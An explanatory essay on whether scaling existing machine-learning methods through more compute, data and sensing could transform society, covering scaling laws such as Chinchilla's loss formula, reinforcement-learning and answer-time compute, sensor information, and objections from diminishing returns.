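# Can progress in existing machine learning alone transform society?

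## The argument and what it claims

In machine learning, a program works out its own rules from data, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. Search engines, translation services, speech recognition and chatbots all depend on it. Forecasters disagree about how much new science machine learning still needs to transform society. Some expect no effect on the scale of electricity's until researchers find a new idea about how machines can learn or reason. Others think existing methods may be enough, as long as computing power gets cheaper, data sets grow and sensors such as cameras spread.

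This second view is a conditional claim, and it leaves open how fast the change comes. O'Reilly (2019), in *Gradually, then suddenly*, argued that small technical changes, including those in sensors and AI, accumulate until the world looks different. ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from a Washington technology-policy think tank, traces a steady evolution from the binary logic of the 1930s through mainframes, microprocessors and the internet to AI. Both describe much the same process, but the size of the individual steps is a poor guide to the size of their combined effect, which is the point in dispute.

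### How a model learns, and what compute and sensors add

The simplest case is supervised learning, in which the training data include the right answers. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015) uses handwritten digits as an example. A computer represents a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels as a list of 4,096 numbers. The first layer of a neural network multiplies that list by a table of adjustable numbers, called weights, and then applies a simple non-linear step to each result, such as replacing negative values with zero. The output goes into the next layer, and the last layer produces ten numbers, which are the probabilities of the digits 0 to 9.

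At first the weights are arbitrary, so the answers are worthless. A formula called the loss function measures how far each answer is from the right one, and a procedure called gradient descent slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that most reduces the loss. After enough repetitions, the network can classify digits that were not in its training data. Language models learn in much the same way by predicting the next word of a text, where the right answer is the word that actually comes next. In reinforcement learning, the model chooses actions, and a reward takes the place of the right answer.

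Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of examples processed (for a language model, words or fragments of words). Each weight costs about two operations when the network produces an answer and about four more when the training procedure works out the correction. A digit classifier with one middle layer of 100 neurons has 4,096 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 410,600 weights. Showing it 10,000 images fifty times over costs about 1.2 trillion FLOP, a trivial job for a laptop. But $N$ and $D$ multiply: ten times the weights and ten times the examples cost a hundred times the compute.

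Compute cannot supply information that the inputs lack. Suppose two apples look identical in photographs, but one is rotten inside. A model given only the photographs will give the same answer for both apples, so it will get one wrong no matter how large it is. The error that remains even with unlimited data and compute is called the irreducible error. Adding a sensor that scans beneath the skin changes the inputs and lowers this error.

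Sensors also produce training data. Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2014) that a huge amount of data was already available, including records of online behaviour and readings from smartphone sensors.

### Five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. The computing power, data and sensing available for machine learning will keep growing.
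2. The performance of existing methods rises as these resources grow.
3. The gains reach tasks that matter to the economy, the state or daily life.
4. People and organisations then automate those tasks, or change how they do them.
5. The sum of these changes is a large social change.

Premise 2 has the most quantitative support. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) cites research on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating a model's error to its size, data and training compute, as evidence that performance depends on all three. The error is usually average prediction error, and a lower average does not guarantee that a model can do somebody's job, so premise 3 needs separate evidence. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* records a disagreement on this point. Barnett suggests that perhaps one or two major hurdles remain, such as the ability to act as an agent over time. Erdil expects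 more to appear as researchers clear the visible ones, and he doubts that even large gains in compute would solve more than one further major domain.

Premise 4 concerns people more than machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on how quickly capability turns into economic and social change, and notes that electricity took decades to show up in productivity figures. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms, describes a less familiar obstacle. It attributes the modest effects so far to AI models being fairly poor at coordinating, even though they match people on many separate tasks, while human teams combine people with different strengths. On premise 5, *AI and the Economy* (2026) holds that technology alone does not determine the long-run outcome, because weak institutions or bad policy can spoil the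 gains.

The argument holds only if all five premises are true. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together a probability of 0.8⁵, or about one in three. The premises support one another to some degree. Revenue from systems in use pays for the next round of computing power, so premise 1 is more likely if premise 4 holds.

### Three versions of the argument

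Writers who say that "existing" AI could transform society may mean any of three things, and the three need different premises.

| Version | What stays fixed | What changes | Premises needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen models | The trained models themselves | Only how people use them | 3 (as a claim about present ability), 4, 5 |
| Fixed methods | Network design and training procedure | Compute, data and sensing | 1 to 5 |
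| Fixed methods with routine tuning | The general approach | Compute, data, sensing and many small adjustments | 1 to 5, with 2 relaxed: performance rises with resources and tuning together |

The frozen version makes the strongest claim because it allows the fewest improvements to today's models. If today's models were enough to transform society, larger models built by the same methods would presumably be enough too, and so would larger and better-tuned ones. But those improved models could be enough even if today's are not.

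Defenders of the frozen version think that firms have barely begun to use the AI they already have. Forecasters call this gap capability overhang, and its size is disputed. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel (2025) disagrees with people who say that present systems would change the economy far more than the internet did even if all AI progress stopped. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can.) He denies that stodgy management is the reason the largest companies have not rebuilt their work around language models. He argues that it is hard to get ordinary humanlike labour out of the models because they lack some fundamental abilities, above all continual learning, which would let a model keep improving from experience on the job. Patel had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying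 to build small tools for his podcast. TheZvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, reports a happier experience, saying that once the technology is ready and he has worked out how to make AI do something, the job is done.

Neither man's experience is much evidence about the whole economy. Patel was also writing about the models of June 2025, so the frozen claim and the objection to it both need a date when they are repeated.

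In a May 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the fixed-methods version of the claim, that the algorithms of that time could automate white-collar work if given enough data. He suggested training a model first on recordings of people doing their jobs, ideally "every screen in America", and then using reinforcement learning with rewards that are easy to check, such as whether a website stays up and whether people like it. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether longer tasks would slow progress, because the model waits longer for any sign of success and each attempt uses more compute. Trenton Bricken, also of Anthropic, answered that people cope by breaking a task up and practising the hard parts, and that good enough models could do the same. Douglas conceded that physical processes limit the speed of progress in some fields, such as biology,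 where researchers have to wait for cells to grow.

The speaker also said in the interview that robots lag behind coding assistants because the internet holds an enormous record of software engineering but no comparable record of human movement. The speaker thought robotics would also be close to solved if there were motion-capture data on a reasonable fraction of the population. This is the purest form of the argument from sensing, but it is a conjecture, since nobody has collected such data.

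The third version of the argument adds routine tuning, which makes it more realistic because hardly anyone scales up a method without adjusting it. In 2015 Open Philanthropy described these adjustments as changing the number or shape of the layers, choosing a different loss function, and presenting easy data before hard data. Gradient descent could not find many of these settings because they take discrete values, so researchers relied on judgement and repeated trials. In a 2024 interview, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern described progress in deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) as compute plus data plus trial and error.

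Some prominent researchers doubt that this recipe still works. Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the 2012 paper that set off much of the excitement about large neural networks. In November 2025 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the field was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research, because models generalise dramatically worse than people do. If he is right, the fixed-methods version fails somewhere between premises 2 and 3, unless tuning can fix generalisation.

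### When a new idea counts as a breakthrough

Once tuning counts as part of an existing method, an enthusiast can call any new idea tuning, and a sceptic can call any tweak a breakthrough. To test either label, we can estimate how much compute and data the best earlier method would have needed to match the performance that the change made possible on a given task, and compare that with what the changed method needed.

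Suppose the earlier method needs $k$ times as much compute. If the compute that developers can afford doubles every year, the earlier method catches up after $\log_2 k$ years, which is three years for $k = 8$ and about twenty for $k = 1{,}000{,}000$. The idea was an incremental improvement if $k is small, because developers could have reached the same result by waiting a little longer. It was a conceptual breakthrough if $k$ is enormous, or if the earlier method's error levels off above the target, because no feasible budget would have been enough. People can reasonably disagree about the wide range in between. Estimating $k$ also involves training runs that nobody carried out, so the estimate is rarely better than an informed guess.

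Even so, the test can contradict the popular history of the field. Convolutional networks, which reuse the same small pattern detector across a whole image, produced much of the progress in image recognition after 2012. As the three researchers told Open Philanthropy, Yann LeCun had invented them at Bell Labs more than twenty years earlier. The newer networks were much larger and ran on graphics processors with far more computing power. Judged against what researchers already knew in the 1990s, the progress looks more like the result of greater resources than of a new idea. Speech recognition is harder to classify. Engineers replaced an older statistical model of sound with a neural network, and some laboratories later also replaced the model of how sounds follow one another. According to the notes, these were large-scale architectural changes. Whether they were breakthroughs depends on how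 much the older models would have improved with more data.

The test also needs a date. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmarks on the road to present language models:

- neural networks, in the 1950s
- the multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network, in 1967
- modern deep learning, in 2010
- the transformer, a network design that lets each word in a passage draw on the others, in 2017
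- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, in 2022
- chain of thought, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, in 2024

A writer in 2015 who spoke of existing methods had only the first three. A writer in 2026 has all six.

Someone who claimed in 2015 that existing methods would suffice can cite chatbots as evidence only if the transformer and the two later ideas were tuning, meaning that older networks would have achieved the same results with a feasible amount of extra compute. If any of the three was a breakthrough, chatbots support only the 2026 version of the claim, which is much easier to defend because more methods existed by then.

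### What three researchers expected in 2015

The conversation behind those 2015 notes took place on 21 March and 28 April. Holden Karnofsky, managing director of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, spoke with Chris Olah; Dario Amodei, then at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory; and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford. Olah and Amodei later helped found Anthropic. Open Philanthropy wrote up the main points without giving probabilities, and mostly without saying who held which view.

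By the time of the notes, machine learning had been applied to recommendation systems, search, machine translation, speech recognition, handwriting recognition (for depositing cheques, for example), self-driving cars, finance, and reading street numbers from Google's street photographs. For the next five years or so, the notes list areas of likely or hoped-for progress, including better translation and voice recognition, dialogue systems, text summaries, medical diagnosis, credit decisions, customer-service call centres, power-grid management and the automation of steps in biology. Other candidates for automation were driving, drug discovery, graduate students' laboratory work, programming and routine mathematics.

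The researchers were most definite about manufacturing. They saw no deep algorithmic obstacle to automating most of it, given the visual processing already possible in 2015. The remaining engineering problem was extremely difficult, and somebody would have to solve it separately for each application.

Other passages in the same notes make that judgement seem less certain. Robots did well when they could stay in one place, but they had much more trouble moving through unfamiliar places and were not very good at picking up objects, which many factory jobs involve. The notes describe robotics as a separate field and suggest talking to a roboticist, which Open Philanthropy did that July (*A conversation with Russell Stewart*, 2015).

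The researchers also observed that returns are strongly non-linear between 90% and 100% automation. The notes do not explain why, but the likely reason is that as long as a process still needs a person for its last tenth, the employer must keep that person on hand and the process can run no faster than they work. This suggests that steady technical gains may have little economic effect for years, and that a small final gain may then have a large one.

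They also thought that progress would depend on more than engineering. They expected other areas to matter more once the easy gains from supervised learning were gone, including learning from unlabelled data, systems that act in the world, and networks that can carry a general rule from one domain to another. They pointed to a large lag between the newest techniques and those in everyday commercial use (their example was matching people on dating websites), and warned that professions may resist automation of their own work. Overall, the conversation supports a limited form of the argument, in which 2015 methods could change many particular kinds of work.

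### How large a change counts

The answer depends most on the meaning of "transform society", the vaguest phrase in the question. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) sorts possible transformations into three levels. All three involve practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo. The levels differ in breadth (how many areas of life are affected) and extremity (how large the effect is).

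| Level | Kind of change | Historical comparison | Suggested route through AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible, mainly in one domain | Nuclear weapons and warfare | Wider use of current capabilities |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible across most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Larger language models, or reinforcement learning from recorded data |
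| Radically transformative | As above, and extreme enough to shift the measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together perform most economically relevant tasks |

The middle level corresponds to what economists call a general-purpose technology, which starts with much room for improvement, becomes widely used for many purposes, and spills over into other fields. A broad rise in productivity is one key sign of such a technology.

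Even the frozen version of the argument has a fair chance at the narrow level. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find it plausible that wider use of existing AI, with no further technical advance, could irreversibly change policing or war, and cite surveillance and drone swarms as examples. This level doesn't require the whole economy to change, so premises 3 to 5 have to hold in only one domain. In August 2015, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* raised the larger possibility that narrower AI might change the world significantly before anyone built a fully general system.

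For change on the scale of electricity, the fixed-methods version is the natural candidate. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone propose two routes. The first is simply to train larger language models on more text. The second is reinforcement learning from recorded data, which still had an unsolved technical problem when they wrote, because a model trained on past records may meet situations that the records do not cover. They leave open whether widespread adoption of current systems would be enough by itself.

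The radical level is a different matter, and here the vocabulary causes trouble, because the best-known definition of "transformative AI" belongs at this level and not at the middle one. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more concrete definition that a system could meet in any of three ways:

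- by doing all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition
- by performing, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or over half of world wages
- by being itself the main driver of the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be

Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, found that most newcomers underestimated how large a change transformative AI meant. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the two world wars, or the second and third industrial revolutions. Electrification was part of the second industrial revolution, so AI could match electricity's impact and clearly transform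 society at Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level, yet still fall far short of transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense.

Karnofsky also did not claim that existing methods would reach such a high bar. He saw a real possibility that further work on deep learning, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope, would produce transformative AI. He put the chance of developing transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. That figure covers every route, including those that depend on new ideas, so he would have given existing methods alone the same probability or a lower one.

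## Training experiments: what more compute, data and sensing buy

The second of the five premises, that performance rises with resources, is the easiest to test in a laboratory. Researchers keep the learning method fixed, train models with different amounts of data or compute, and plot the error. The results are regular enough for developers to plan large training runs around them, but they are much less useful for predicting what the trained systems will be good for.

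### From learning curves to scaling laws

Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research reported an influential early training experiment in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001). The task was to choose the right word from a set that writers often confuse, such as "principal" and "principle". Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so they could train on up to a billion words, when comparable work used a million or fewer. The four fairly simple learning methods they tried were still becoming more accurate at a billion words. Banko and Brill suggested that the field reconsider how it divided its money between designing algorithms and collecting text.

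In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu repeated the exercise with neural networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each domain the error fell in proportion to $D^{-\beta}$, where $D$ is the amount of data and $\beta$ was between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the error takes about seven times as much data when $\beta$ is 0.35, and about 20,000 times as much when it is 0.07. Better network designs lowered the error at every data size but hardly changed $\beta$, so switching to a better design had roughly the same effect as multiplying the data by a fixed factor.

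*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) reviewed this literature and found mixed results. Several groups reported power laws, provided that the model grew along with the data, but another group fitted a logarithm. In an experiment that kept the model at one size, a larger data set helped only marginally, which is a good reason to vary both model size and data size.

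In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI varied model size and the amount of training text. They found that a language model's loss fell predictably as its size increased over many orders of magnitude. They also calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (another word for weights), and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, fitted this approach. Each trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

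The rule turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, traced part of the mistake to the schedule on which a training run makes gradually smaller adjustments to the model. This schedule should match the planned length of the run, but Kaplan's group used the same one for every model and took some of its measurements partway through. A model partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point. Training on less text therefore looked less effective than it was, which helped bias the result towards larger models. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

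Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They analysed the results in three ways, and each time found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in roughly equal proportion as compute increases. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, over seven percentage points higher than Gopher.

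Chinchilla was an incremental improvement that used the same kind of network and the same compute, but divided the compute better. It also used a newer version of the adjustment procedure and stored its weights more precisely during training, and in a smaller trial those two changes clearly helped by themselves. Both still count as routine engineering in the sense used here.

### The formula, and what a hundredfold increase buys

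One of the three analyses fitted a formula to the final losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the average error in predicting the next token, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The first term, $E$, is the irreducible error. It remains even for a predictor that knows every regularity of language, because writers can continue the same text in different ways. The second term is the error from using a finite model, which cannot represent every regularity. The third is the error from finite training, since the model sees only a sample of text and is adjusted a limited number of times. The last two terms together are the reducible loss.

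Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Chinchilla is a convenient starting point. It has $N = 70$ billion parameters and was trained on $D = 1.4$ trillion tokens, so by the rule of thumb $C \approx 6ND$, its training used about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

| Change | Compute | Model term | Data term | Reducible loss | Total loss |
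|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1× | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| Ten times the parameters | 10× | 0.038 | 0.163 | 0.201 | 1.891 |
| Ten times the tokens | 10× | 0.083 | 0.086 | 0.169 | 1.859 |
| Ten times both | 100× | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.124 | 1.814 |

A hundred times the compute therefore halves the reducible loss, and each further hundredfold increase would roughly halve it again. The first increase lowers the total loss by only 6%, because most of it is irreducible. On average, the starting model is as uncertain as someone choosing among 6.9 equally likely tokens. For the larger model the number is 6.1, and for a perfect predictor it would still be 5.4.

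The table also shows that model size and training data cannot fully substitute for each other. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens would have a reducible loss of 0.163, about two-thirds of the original model's.

For a fixed compute budget, the best split between model size and training text is the point at which 1% more of either would reduce the loss equally, which happens when $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. For Chinchilla, the left side is 0.028 and the right side is 0.046, so by this formula even Chinchilla was too large and trained on too little text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which introduced Chinchilla, notes that the formula gives an optimum of about 40 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget, while the paper's other two analyses give close to 70 billion.

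Many developers deliberately depart from the optimum. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects many users may train a smaller model on far more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model costs less to run for each answer.

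### How far the formula holds

Later researchers have refitted the formula several times, and its general shape has held up better than its constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of Hoffmann's data and fitted the same equation again. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted it to C4, a public collection of web text, with the two exponents set equal, and got 0.353 for both. With that value, ten times the parameters and tokens would leave 44% of the reducible loss, compared with 50% under Hoffmann's constants. Given such differences, the third decimal place in the table above is not reliable.

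*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best number of tokens per parameter changes with compute raised to the power $(\alpha-\beta)/(\alpha+\beta)$. The closer the exponents are, the less this ratio changes, and if they are equal it stays constant. Hoffmann's published values give a power of about 0.1, so the best ratio would rise by a little over half for each hundredfold increase in compute.

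The equation also fits diffusion language models, which restore a corrupted passage in several steps, whereas ordinary language models write one token after another. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found similar exponents for both kinds, although diffusion models did best with 2.2 to 6.7 times more training data than the Chinchilla rule prescribes, and a correspondingly smaller model. Such regularities seem to hold across a broad family of methods, and developers have since fitted comparable curves to driving models and recommendation systems.

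The formula's weak point is extrapolation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) confirmed that it describes Hoffmann's complete data set well. But a useful scaling law has to predict large runs from small ones, and when the formula was fitted only to the smaller runs, its predictions for larger runs got much worse as the gap in compute widened. Hoffmann and colleagues had also noticed a slight curve where the theory has a straight line. Their comparison of models at fixed amounts of compute used runs of no more than $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, so the last row of the table is for about 20,000 times as much compute as the largest of those runs. That row is only a reasonable guess at what more compute would achieve.

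### Reinforcement learning and computation at answer time

Since late 2024, developers have put much of their additional compute into reinforcement learning after the initial training on text, and into longer computation when the model answers a question. The formula above is about text prediction, so it doesn't describe either of these uses.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a prominent early result in its January 2025 report on the model DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek took a model already trained on text, set it problems with checkable answers and rewarded it mainly for getting them right, with no worked human solutions to imitate. This additional training compute raised accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek then raised accuracy to 86.7% by using more compute to answer, having the model attempt each problem 64 times and taking the most common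 answer.

How reinforcement learning scales became clearer in October 2025, when Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues published *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, based on more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve. In slightly simplified notation:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{half}}/C)^{s}}$$

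As compute increases, the success rate rises from $R_0$ towards a ceiling, $R_{\max}$. $C_{\text{half}}$ is the compute needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and $s$ sets how steep the curve is. Suppose, for illustration, that a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60% and $s$ is 1. It reaches 40% at $C_{\text{half}}$, 56% with ten times as much compute and 59.6% with a hundred times as much. Any further compute can add at most 0.4 percentage points.

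Most of the design choices that Khatri and colleagues tested changed how fast a model approached its performance ceiling. A few changed the ceiling itself, as did using a larger model or allowing longer answers. Once they had a stable recipe, they could predict the rest of a run from its early part, including for a run of 100,000 processor-hours. These results support the claim that more compute improves existing methods predictably, but they are also evidence against the view that compute alone is enough, because performance on a fixed recipe levels off well before perfection.

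Computation at answer time is easier to analyse. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, and something can recognise a correct solution, then $k$ attempts succeed with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that is right one time in five would solve the problem 89% of the time with ten attempts. Software tests and formal proofs come close to providing the necessary check. For a legal opinion or a business plan, there is often no easy way to check the answer, so the method relies on a vote among the attempts, which helps only if the right answer is the most common one. Real attempts are also far from independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

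A model can also think for longer within a single attempt. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), trained a model on just 1,000 reasoning examples. They could make it keep reasoning by inserting the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. This raised its AIME 2024 score from 50% to 57%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is two more correct answers. This result is suggestive, but DeepSeek's is much stronger evidence.

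Answer-time computation also affects how large a model should be. Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size, so it can make four attempts with the compute Gopher uses for one. The more attempts a developer expects to run, the stronger the case for training a small model for longer.

### Why a new sensor acts differently

Compute and data shrink the reducible terms of the formula but leave $E$ alone. If $X$ is the input and $Y$ the answer, then $E$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known, which information theorists write as $H(Y \mid X)$. A second sensor with reading $Z$ changes the floor to

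$$H(Y \mid X, Z) = H(Y \mid X) - I(Y; Z \mid X)$$

The last term is the information the new sensor gives about the answer beyond what the old one gave. It is never negative, and it is zero if the new sensor only repeats the old one.

Suppose half of the apples that look identical in photographs are rotten inside. A photograph then leaves one bit of uncertainty about each apple, the same as a coin toss, so even the best classifier is wrong half the time. A scanner that is right 90% of the time about both good and rotten apples reduces the uncertainty to about 0.47 bits and the error rate to 10%.

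A better sensor can also help more modestly, by making each example more valuable. Tucker and colleagues treat better-placed sensors this way, as though the developer had a constant factor more data. If every example became worth two, the data term in Hoffmann's formula would fall by about 18%, and $E$ would not change. This fairly describes a sharper microphone that makes the same speech easier to learn from, but it doesn't cover sensors that measure something new.

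Older recordings lack the new sensor's readings, so the developer starts again with a small $D$. The floor drops, but the data term is higher at first and falls as new recordings accumulate.

How reliably a car detects pedestrians can depend heavily on whether its sensors fail together. In an illustration with invented rates, a camera misses 2% of pedestrians and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, misses 1%. The car brakes if either one detects somebody.

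| Arrangement | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|
| Camera alone | 2% (1 in 50) |
| Lidar alone | 1% (1 in 100) |
| Both, failing independently | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) |
| Both, with half of the lidar's misses shared | about 0.51% (1 in 200) |
| Both, with all of the lidar's misses shared | 1% (1 in 100) |

The third row is 0.02 × 0.01, which assumes the two sensors fail independently. In the fourth row, half of the lidar's misses are people hidden behind parked vans, whom the camera cannot see either. They make up 0.5% of all pedestrians, and chance failures add very little to that, so the combined system misses about 25 times as many people as in the third row. In the last row, the camera adds nothing.

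Adding up the accuracy of separate sensors is therefore a poor way to estimate how well the pair will perform. Designers need to know how often both fail at once, which takes a lot of driving to measure because such failures are rare. A car that brakes when either sensor detects something will also brake for the false alarms of both. A larger network or more training examples might reduce the camera's 2% miss rate without a lidar, in cases where the person is visible in the image but the network overlooked them.

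### The objection from diminishing returns

Each halving of the reducible loss takes a hundredfold increase in compute, and some researchers concluded that such increases would soon become unaffordable. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,058 research papers and compared the error rates of published systems with the computing power they used.

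The argument starts from statistical theory. Error falls at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes at least four times as many. Deep networks tend to have more parameters than examples, so the network has to grow fourfold too. Training compute depends on the number of examples multiplied by the number of parameters, so it grows sixteenfold. If performance is defined as one divided by the error, compute must rise at least with the fourth power of performance.

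The published systems did worse than that. On ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs, compute rose with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error took about 500 times as much compute. The 95% confidence interval ran from the seventh power to nearly the fourteenth. Thompson and colleagues estimated a power of around 50 for machine translation, using a rougher measure of compute based on hardware and running time. At that rate, cutting translation errors by a tenth would take nearly 200 times the compute, and halving them about $10^{15}$ times.

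They also estimated what such targets would cost in dollars. Gradient Flow's *One Simple Chart* highlighted the projected cost of one ImageNet target, $100 billion. Thompson told Synced (2020) that the cost of training a system would rise from millions or tens of millions of dollars to hundreds of millions or billions. He and his colleagues did not expect anyone to pay for the extreme targets. They expected deep learning to stall unless researchers found dramatically more efficient methods.

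The extrapolation was a poor guide for translation, which kept improving even though nobody has ever had $10^{15}$ times the computing power of a 2020 translation system. It is hard to say how far errors have fallen on the original scale. In the 2024 round of WMT, the annual contest that supplied Thompson's benchmark, general-purpose language models were among the winners in most language pairs. The organisers, Tom Kocmi and colleagues, subtitled their findings "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet". The second half of that subtitle is also fair, since tools such as Google Translate still have significant problems with accuracy, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Future of AI*.

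Developers improved translation by training large models on text of every kind, which disproved the assumption that they would have to scale up their existing dedicated systems. The same training produced many other abilities, so its cost was shared among them. Methods also changed. VentureBeat's *MIT researchers warn that deep learning is approaching computational limits* noted that Google's Transformer had outperformed an earlier Google translation model with 61 times less compute, three years after the earlier model appeared. That counts against Thompson's forecast, but it doesn't support the view that methods can stay fixed.

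The translation estimate was also shaky. Thompson and colleagues used BLEU, a score that measures how closely a translation matches a human reference. A translation gets the maximum score only if it is identical to the reference, and they acknowledged that even a human translator may not achieve that. Part of the measured "error" is therefore irreducible, and a regression that ignores this will overstate how much compute progress requires. Hoffmann's constants show how large the effect can be. Between the first and last rows of the loss table, total loss falls by 6% for a hundredfold increase in compute, which implies that compute rises with about the 70th power of performance. Subtracting the irreducible loss reduces that to roughly the 7th power. Irreducible error may also explain some of the exponent of 50 for translation. The 2022 revision of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*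 dropped the translation estimate for a simpler reason, which was that computing power had varied too little between systems to give a reliable slope.

The ImageNet estimates changed greatly over the same two years. In 2020 Thompson and colleagues estimated that reaching a 5% error rate would take $10^5$ times more computing. In the revision they estimated 567 times more, at a cost of about a billion dollars. The best error rate had fallen from about 11.5% to 9%, and with more data the estimated exponent had dropped from about 14 to 10.8. These two changes account for almost the whole difference, since (11.5/5)¹⁴ is about 116,000 and (9/5)¹⁰·⁸ is about 570. When the exponent is this large, even a modest correction to it changes the forecast a lot.

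Controlled experiments and surveys of published systems also measure different things. Hoffmann's models shared a design, so the differences between them came from size and data, whereas Thompson's systems came from many laboratories with different designs and aims. One commenter on the Alignment Forum's page for *[Preprint] The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) complained that the first version had ignored existing research on scaling. The revision defends the broader approach as a way to track the progress of a whole field, including its changes of method. That is reasonable, but the resulting slope doesn't show how a particular method would perform with more compute.

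Thompson was right that training costs would rise. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimated that the compute cost of a final training run grew about threefold a year between 2009 and 2022. In April 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024), which covers research up to January 2023, similarly concluded that progress relied on exponential increases in inputs and was unlikely to last long without greater algorithmic progress. A weaker form of Thompson's objection therefore holds. Returns to compute do diminish, but whether they diminish too fast depends on how much the next gain is worth to the people paying for it.

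### From lower loss to useful tasks

A scaling law predicts a model's average error over a vast number of tokens, so it can't establish whether the model will get better at useful work. Most of those tokens, such as the second half of a common phrase, have no practical importance, and a gain on the few that carry an argument or a calculation may barely change the average.

Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in all 19 categories of a large test collection, including mathematics, but it did worse than Gopher in four MMLU subjects. It scored 32% against Gopher's 37% in college mathematics and trailed by less in econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Some of these tests have only about a hundred questions, so part of the gap may be chance. Still, anyone who had used the loss to predict which model would score higher in college mathematics would have picked the wrong one.

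A system's value can also jump while its performance rises smoothly, as Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt observed in 2015 about the last tenth of automation. Tucker and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which become a mass product only after passing a performance threshold. They add that gains near a performance ceiling can still be valuable, because a highly reliable system can provide the input to another system.

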